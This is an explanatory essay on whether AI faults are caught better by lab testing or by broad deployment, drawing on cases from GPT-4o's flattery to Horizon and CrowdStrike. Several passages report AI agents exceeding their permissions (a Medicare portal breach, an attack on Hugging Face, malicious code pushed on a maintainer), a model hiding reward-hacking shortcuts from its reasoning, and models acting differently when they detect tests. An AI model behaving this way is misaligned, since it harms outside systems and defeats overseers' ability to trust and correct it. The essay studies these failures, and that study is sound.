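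Such tests are hard to disguise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated frontier lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real work, since a good result means less if they can.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for cases where awareness of a test affected what the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behavior changed,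 so readers cannot tell how much to discount the results. Running each scenario twice, with and without the clues that suggest a test, could help measure the change.

The worst case is a model that can deceive people and recognize tests. Apollo Research (2026), a safety research organization, warns that such a model could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently after release, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding this. There is no comparable evidence that the 96% of cases in AISI's test involved deception, but the figure still weakens the case for relying on lab tests alone. Ordinary use gives better evidence of how a model behaves in real situations, if someone can see what it did.

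### Five faults and how they came to light

Past cases show who tends to notice which kinds of errors. Two of the five below have a longer record of what happened after the first warnings, though they are not about modern AI agents or chatbots.

| Case | Fault | Who noticed | How long it took | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | An update made ChatGPT excessively flattering | Users, though a few testers had sensed a problem | About three days after release | Users who got praise when they needed honest advice |
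| Epic's sepsis predictor | The tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases | University researchers with hospital records | More than two years from the first data they studied to publication | Possibly patients whose treatment came late |
| UK Post Office Horizon | Accounting software showed cash shortfalls that did not exist | Branch operators, within months | About 20 years until a court accepted it | More than 900 people who faced prosecution, and many others who lost money |
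| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal, June 2026 | An internal agent broke into an Australian government website | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days to find, and 84 until the agency saw the warning | The agency, with no sign of access to personal records |
| Google's training penalty, disclosed October 2026 | A model in training hid more of its shortcuts | Google staff | Unknown | Nobody outside Google |

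The GPT-4o case is good evidence for broad use. OpenAI released an update to the model on April 25, 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. Flattery is easy to recognize in a single conversation and to show to other people, so users probably reported a large share of the failures.

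OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, but it had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the good results. It also suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. Users' reactions hid the problem during the trial, because a trial that asks people whether they like a model will miss faults they enjoy. Their reactions exposed the problem after release, but may also have helped cause it.

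Hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool, but wide use did not make its error rate obvious. Doctors expect any warning system to miss some patients, so each missed case looked ordinary. In a 2021 paper, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the tool's alerts with the records of about 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The tool had missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Outside researchers with good records gave hospitals a clear picture of the tool's errors, which neither the company's testing nor ordinary use had done.

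The Horizon case shows how little noticing errors early can achieve. The Post Office began installing the software, built by Fujitsu, in 1999, and some of the people who ran its branches soon reported shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else had the problem. It demanded that they repay the money and took hundreds to court, where English judges had to presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. Ten years later, after 555 claimants had sued as a group, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

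The software was centralized and its users were spread across the country, as is largely true of today's AI models. Users had most of the evidence, but each had only a small part of it. The organization that could have combined their reports had reasons not to believe them. If 14,000 branches had each run their own software, a fault in one might have harmed fewer people, but probably no newspaper would have found seven matching stories.

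Users could hardly have found the fault in Google's case. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without doing what the task requires. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then wrote about shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

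According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further passage about a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first one.

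Only someone with the training records could make that comparison. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The run was small and did not feed into any product, so Google found the fault before it could affect users. Of the five cases, this one best supports lab-centered development, though it depends on staff choosing to look and the lab choosing to publish.

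### Agent incidents inside the labs

Labs have been slower to notice what their own agents do to other people's systems. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

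The Medicare case has the most detailed public timeline. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance program, and an agency called Services Australia runs it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament:

- June 19: An internal OpenAI agent, working on a task about medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data. It lacks the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.
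- August 12: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- September 10: OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public.
- September 11: Staff find the email in a daily check, about 36 hours after it arrived.
- September 15: The agency confirms the weakness in its portal.
- September 19: The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach.

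OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that Albanese also complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach.

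OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell the agency. The Australian side then took nine days to pass the news to the top of government. A law requiring prompt reporting could shorten the 29 days but not the 54, because a lab cannot report what it has not found. The agency does not seem to have noticed the breach on its own either. The people affected by an agent may not know it was there, so having many potential witnesses did not help.

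Anthropic had similar trouble. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. They revealed a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access.

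Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Only an organization that holds all the records can search on that scale, which is an advantage of central control. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it was found partly because outsiders had asked to see the material.

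AISI noticed an incident in its own testing much sooner. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, it ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the most serious action, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI (2026) identified the incident before the end of July and says that it caused no real-world harm. AISI may have been faster partly because investigators can examine 122 runs closely but can't read billions.

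These incidents change the comparison between labs and the public. The earlier calculation assumed the lab would run 100,000 tests, but labs now run agents as much as a public product does, often enough to produce very rare failures, and have no customers to complain about them. These failures can also affect people outside the lab. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that the public learned of the attack from a statement on OpenAI's website.

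### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI to the public in steps, a policy it calls iterative deployment. It tried an early version in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes from smallest to largest between February and November while it watched for misuse. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to understand and adapt to the technology, and lets developers learn from many small mistakes while the systems are still fairly weak.

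Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, intending to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and ahead of time. His main reason was that people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI, so they won't prepare properly until they see it. Even if his company went straight for superintelligence, he said, it would release the result gradually.

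Patel also argued that airplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable largely because people used them, found failures and fixed them, and that it is hard to name a technology that became safe mostly through thinking in advance. The comparison has some force, but aviation also has investigators who collect wreckage and flight records after each crash and send their findings to every airline. Without that system, flying more planes would have caused more crashes and people would have learned much less from them.

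A staged release is meant to provide the benefits of use while putting fewer people at risk. In the calculation above, the attentive trial group took only ten days longer than the general public to find the fault, and found it after two failures instead of 1,000. The advantage depends on choosing people who can recognize the problem. Cyber defenders, for example, are well suited to finding security problems but would probably not notice an error about housing benefits.

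Small groups also take longer to find rare failures. If the failure happened once in ten million conversations, the same trial group would take about 200 days to report it. At the current pace of AI progress, the lab would probably have a much more capable model by then. It would have to either wait and give up much of its lead, or release the model sooner and leave the public to find the remaining failures.

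### Harms that cannot be undone

The main objection to learning from public use is that failures harm the public. Someone who took bad medical advice from a flattering chatbot did not agree to be a test subject, and the next user benefits from the correction. This may be acceptable for small, reversible harms. Most products have some faults that only customers find, and people who know a model is new can treat its answers with more care.

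Finding errors through broad use is much harder to accept when one failure could kill many people, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The same formula gives the chance of seeing a failure and the chance that it happens. Suppose a model gives such help once in a billion conversations. With 100 million conversations a day, there is a 95% chance that it will do so within 30 days. More users would reveal the failure sooner only because the harm would happen sooner. Most conversations do not involve anyone who wants a weapon, but the same calculation applies to the smaller number that do.

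Staged release helps here only if early users try to cause the failure under controlled conditions and can stop before any harm occurs. If the last stage releases the model's weights openly, it can't be undone. Altman accepts part of the objection in his essay, writing that the balance of benefits and risks could shift as systems become more powerful, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

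A lab that ran 100,000 tests would have about one chance in 10,000 of finding a one-in-a-billion failure. Targeted attacks on the model improve those odds, and forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can warn of a danger that no test has yet produced. Both methods are weakest against a determined attacker, who will keep trying requests that the testers did not think of.

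## Which path makes errors easier to correct?

Fixing a known error requires someone with both the technical ability to change the system everywhere it runs and the willingness to do so. The Post Office could have pressed Fujitsu to repair Horizon, but it was unwilling and spent years denying that the system was at fault. A hospital that rents a faulty model may be eager to repair it but unable to.

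### Withdrawing, recalling and replacing a model

A hosted model, which runs only on its provider's servers, is the easiest kind to change. Once OpenAI recognized the problem with its flattering GPT-4o update, it corrected the problem in about two days, and users did not have to do anything. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, April 27, 2025. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid creating new faults.

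Governments can also make a lab withdraw a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Within hours, its website listed one of them as unavailable, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Fable 5 then became widely available again, but Newsday reported that Mythos 5 returned only for US organizations with government approval.

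The speed of a withdrawal doesn't show whether it was justified. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objects that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the order was based on a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost a useful product for 18 days because of a small problem, and they had no say in the decision.

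Nobody can withdraw open weights in this way. A developer can publish a repaired version, but everyone who holds the old one has to hear about the repair, install it and test it. Ordinary open-source software has the same problem. In December 2021, the developers of Log4j, a record-keeping component used in a huge number of programs, repaired a severe security flaw. In 2023, the software company Sonatype found that nearly a quarter of new Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions.

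Open weights protect an organization from suddenly losing access to a model. No lab or government could have switched off the copy that the benefits agency had downloaded.

A model, hosted or downloaded, is hard to replace once it is part of a larger system. A company may have tuned it on its own data, written instructions to suit its behavior and connected other programs to its output, and a new model can disrupt any of these. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives a rare estimate of how long replacement takes. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could take six months to replace one Chinese open-weight model embedded in a larger system. At the pace METR reported in November, the time horizons of the best models would more than triple in those six months.

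### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose most serious problem, a British royal commission thought in the early 1900s, was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Whole cities depended on cars by the time traffic deaths, smog and congestion became the obvious problems.

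Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies they could still change easily after discovering a mistake, and to keep alternatives available.

A lab that keeps a model to itself can change it easily but learns little about its effects on schools or welfare offices. Broad integration reveals those effects but also makes the model harder to remove. Staged release is an attempt to learn enough before people come to depend on the model, and it works only if errors appear faster than dependence grows.

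AI models are replaced more quickly than cars, which makes their faults easier to remove. GPT-4o reached ChatGPT in May 2024 and left it in February 2026, so an organization that waits two years may get rid of a faulty model without planning to. The arrangements around the model last longer. If the benefits agency has redesigned its forms for an agent and closed its local offices, it can still correct a fault in one model fairly easily by switching suppliers, but it may struggle to return the decisions to people.

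### When users resist a change

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users disliked the new model's colder manner (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back.

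GPT-4o stayed for another six months. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It made the personalities of its newer models more adjustable, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them built their own versions before the retirement.

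This is imperfect evidence about correction, because OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o to repair a particular fault. It does show that being able to remove a model is different from being willing to keep it offline, since OpenAI could remove GPT-4o at any time but chose to restore it after customers objected. Users who liked a harmful feature could apply the same pressure. They might plausibly have done so for the flattering update, which people in its small trial had seemed to like.

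But the protesters also had useful information. OpenAI had taken away a tool that people used for creative work, and their complaints led the company to change later models. Protest is one of the few ways that users of a hosted model can influence it. A lab can't tell from the number of complaints whether users are reporting an error or objecting to the correction of one.

### Removing open models from thousands of companies

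Companies can become dependent on AI without emotional attachment. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes their warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

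The chairs base this largely on the history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened US networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. The chairs recall in the foreword to the joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that Congress later had to pay to remove it. The removal program cost about $5 billion.

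The comparison probably overstates the difficulty for a single company. Replacing network equipment requires sending crews to thousands of towers, while a company can change a model from an office. DoorDash's six-month estimate applied to one model, and the company said it could switch away from most of the others. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Across the economy, "several years" is easier to believe because nobody has a list of who uses which models. Spending figures are a poor guide to use, since DoorDash and Airbnb had no contracts with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS. One of Airbnb's models summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If that model's developer found a fault in it, the developer might have no customer record of Airbnb and so not know to warn the company. A fault in an American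 open-weight model would spread through companies in the same way and be just as hard to trace, although the chairs worry about the models' Chinese origin.

### One update, 8.5 million crashes

Central control lets a provider repair every system at once, but it also means that one faulty update can break them all. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that large organizations use to detect cyberattacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download the repair, and technicians had to delete the faulty file from them one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

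The 8.5 million computers were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, and organizations with other security software kept working. This is a good argument for having several suppliers. An economy that ran most of its agents on one lab's model would lack that protection.

A hosted AI model would be easier to restore, since the provider would repair its own servers without having to reach each customer's computer. But restoring the model would not undo what its agents had already done. Suppose 1,000 agencies rented the model from the housing benefit example, each deciding 10,000 claims a month, and a bad update rejected every claim. In 78 minutes the agents would wrongly reject about 18,000 people, and caseworkers would have to reopen every case.

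CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. Starting with a small group would have revealed the fault with much less damage, and the company adopted this practice afterward. Releasing in stages also slows down repairs, however. If a lab tries a correction on 1% of users for a day, the other 99% keep the original fault for another day. That delay is sensible when the fault is flattery, but much less so when the model is deleting customers' files.

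### When does competition reward correction?

A company benefits from fixing a fault when customers can see it, dislike it and trace it to the product. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars and social media to show how much traceability matters. When a car crashes, investigators usually know which company's software was driving, so a poor safety record hurts that company.

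The American robotaxi company Cruise shows how serious the consequences of an error in public use can be. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's permits and the company recalled the software in 950 cars. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

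Social media companies rarely face such a direct test. If a teenager becomes depressed after years of scrolling, parents can't easily separate the effect of one company's feed from that of school, family or a competing app. Researchers still disagree about the size of social media's effect. A company that made its feed less absorbing might lose users to competitors and be unable to prove it had helped anyone.

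AI products can resemble either case. If the benefits agency keeps a record of every decision, a lawyer can show that the agency's AI agent miscounted back wages. A chatbot that slowly makes its users more certain of bad ideas is closer to social media. Mistakes by agents that pass work among several companies may be even harder to correct, since each company can blame another.

Tomašev and colleagues describe another way competition can discourage safety. Careful checking makes an agent slower and more expensive. If customers cannot tell careful agents from careless ones, they will buy the cheaper ones, and careful developers will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, but acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

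At frontier labs, competitive pressure affects the pace of development itself. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing all frontier development together.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates say this. He also calls the commercial "race to the bottom" very real. His method depends on practices that job candidates can see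 and care about. It would do little to correct a hidden fault in a model's training, or to encourage a correction that would make a company lose its lead.

### What a lab achieves by stopping

Labs can act earliest, by delaying training of the next model until they are ready. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

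The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, modeled how much a 42-day delay in Anthropic's pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of only two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

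Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones. This would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, because the waits would accumulate over successive models. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

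These forecasts all rest on one model of how AI progress feeds on itself, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also measure something different from Anthropic's stated purpose. Six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule, and a lab can change a training plan far more easily than a model that millions of people already use. The forecasts do suggest that one lab can't give the rest of society much time to prepare by pausing one activity.

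Outsiders also have trouble checking such a decision. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. The announcement doesn't rule this out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, discussed earlier slowdowns with Fortune (2026) and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

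Amodei still opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the strongest AI first. He writes, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. But both think governments should be able to block dangerous training and internal deployment, which would mean that a lab's willingness to stop was no longer the only safeguard.

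### Safeguards for a network that nobody owns

If advanced capability comes from a patchwork of agents, no chief executive can delay it. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for such a network and expect each to catch some of what the others miss. Most of their design assumes a controlled market that agents must enter before they can do business. On the open internet, other organizations would have to enforce the layers piece by piece.

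| Layer | Main measures | Who could impose them on an open network |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limited access to real systems, tamper-proof logs, automatic halts, registered owners | Banks, cloud companies and other organizations, each within its own systems |
| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to manipulation, reliable off switches, containment | Model providers and business customers, though not for agents on private hardware |
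| Monitoring and oversight | Tracking of network-wide risks, independent overseers, tools for reconstructing failures | Nobody fully, because each organization sees only part of the network |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, safety standards, limits on concentrated power | Governments, for owners within their reach |

How much several layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. If two layers always miss the same events, that rises to one in 1,000. This could happen if the agents and the AI systems that monitor them ran on the same model.

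#### Insulation from real systems

Insulation, the first measure in market design, means keeping agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Full insulation would be safest but would make the agents nearly useless, since their economic value comes from affecting the real world. Tomašev and colleagues call this tension the "leakage problem". They favor a sandbox with limited channels, where approved gateways control what information comes in and a person checks important actions before they go out.

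Human checks are practical only at low volume. Spending two minutes on each of the agency's 10,000 monthly decisions would take about 333 hours, or the time of two full-time caseworkers. Checking ten million agent transactions a day at the same speed would take more than 40,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a very capable system could manipulate its reviewers. Even a lab that owns the whole environment can make mistakes, as Anthropic did when a wrong setting connected its supposedly isolated tests to the internet.

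No one can sandbox the whole open internet, but individual organizations can still protect their own systems. A bank can refuse payment instructions from unidentified agents, and a hospital can limit which records an agent may read. These controls protect only the systems that have them, so a small business with an old, easily hacked website is still vulnerable.

#### Off switches and automatic halts

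Tomašev and colleagues want authorized overseers to be able to interrupt any agent, along with all the work it has passed on to others. Suppose the benefits agency stops its agent after the agent has asked a debt collector's agent to recover past payments. Unless somebody has recorded the request, the second agent will keep demanding money. In a controlled market, the operator could use the record to stop both agents. On an open network, the agency would have to find the debt collector and persuade it to act.

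After the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a stock whose price moves too fast. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar triggers for AI agents, which would first raise fees or limit the agents' speed, then, if necessary, pause all nonessential activity. They would keep the exact triggers secret because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Unlike a stock exchange, however, an open network has no operator who can halt all activity, and each company can pause only its own agents.

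#### Liability and gatekeepers

Regulation is the most practical layer of oversight for a network that nobody owns because it applies to people and companies instead of the network itself. Courts already hold a company responsible for harm without first deciding which employee caused it, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar rules for groups of agents. Insurers could then charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. This would give owners a financial reason to correct their agents, provided that someone can trace the harm to an owner in a country that enforces the rules.

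A few gatekeepers can also impose standards on something nobody owns, as browser makers do on the web. Browsers check a website's security certificate before they treat a connection as secure. In 2017, after finding that the security company Symantec had poorly supervised the issuing of certificates, Google announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Websites that used them had to get new ones, or Chrome would warn visitors away. But the change took until late 2018, and Mozilla postponed the last step in its Firefox browser because too many sites still relied on the old certificates.

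Cloud companies, payment services and the largest model providers could play a similar role for agents by refusing to serve any that lacked a registered owner or a working off switch. Agents could still run on private hardware, but they would have trouble renting computers or getting paid. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may even be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can observe transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. This advantage depends on someone recording the transactions.

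Such gatekeepers would bring back some of the central control that broad integration is supposed to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their framework needs some central enforcement and warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture it and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. A payment company with the power to cut off dangerous agents could also use it against a competitor's harmless agent, so the company would need to publish reasons for its decisions and offer a quick appeal to someone outside the company.

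## Can people supervise the AI systems they work with?

A payment company can refuse to serve a dangerous agent, but somebody first has to notice that the agent's work is wrong. Broad integration could provide many people to do this, because everyone who uses an AI tool could also check it. But research suggests that many people who work with AI check its work very little, although some ways of organizing the work lead to much better checking than others.

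### The prediction that work will become supervision

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this with industrialization, before which most jobs involved manual labor. Factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to breakdowns. In the housing benefit example, caseworkers would stop deciding routine claims and instead write the agent's instructions, audit its decisions and take over the difficult cases.

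Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something unusual happens, limits on what a system can access, and reversible actions, rather than expecting people to approve every action. Approving every action would remove most of the benefit of automation, so they think reviewers would start to approve actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win.

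They expect market forces to drive most of this change, with some help from regulation, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." This argument is most convincing when the errors hurt the buyer. A company whose agent deletes the company's database has a strong reason to control the agent better. The benefits agency, by contrast, saves money on caseworkers while the errors hurt 300 claimants a month. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, reports that hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool even though about 88% of its alerts were false alarms in the external test.

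The prediction also assumes that people will be able to supervise AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They accept that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Supervision gets harder as this becomes true of more jobs.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, compared people, AI systems and teams of both on the same tasks. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the teams did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

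Most of those systems were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer research on generative AI. By October 26, 2026, their analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. It measures each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. Human-AI teams scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

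On a task with right and wrong answers, a person and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone if the person rejects a correct answer from the AI or accepts a wrong one. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. The best models are now far better than GPT-4, but a better model does not by itself help a doctor tell which answers to trust.

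A reviewer can go from helping to doing harm without getting any worse at the job. Suppose a caseworker reviews all 10,000 of the benefits agent's monthly decisions, catches half of its errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the agent makes 300 errors, the caseworker removes 150 and adds 97, which leaves 247. If an upgrade cuts the agent's errors to 100, the same caseworker removes 50 and adds 99, which leaves 149, more than the agent made alone. The agency might still want the review if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it adds, a difference that average scores do not capture.

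Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The finding is only a correlation, and the experiments differed widely. AI agents collected and coded the studies, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the finding suggests that giving a person part of the work may be better than asking them to approve all of it.

### A trial in which the combination worked

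Sweden's breast-screening program provides some of the best evidence that doctors can work well with AI. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

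In the final results, published in January 2026, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening caught 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms. Fewer cancers also appeared between screenings in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The task suits human review unusually well because a radiologist can look at a marked area and judge it directly, and the screening program later learns about many of the cancers it missed. But the trial does not show that the remaining human readers were necessary. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another study in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. People might still be needed for unusual cases, or to notice when a software update makes the results worse.

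### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The effect could be smaller in a clinic, where AI systems make mistakes less often and doctors have more reason to be careful because the patients are real.

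A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same set of mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without its help and 39% with it.

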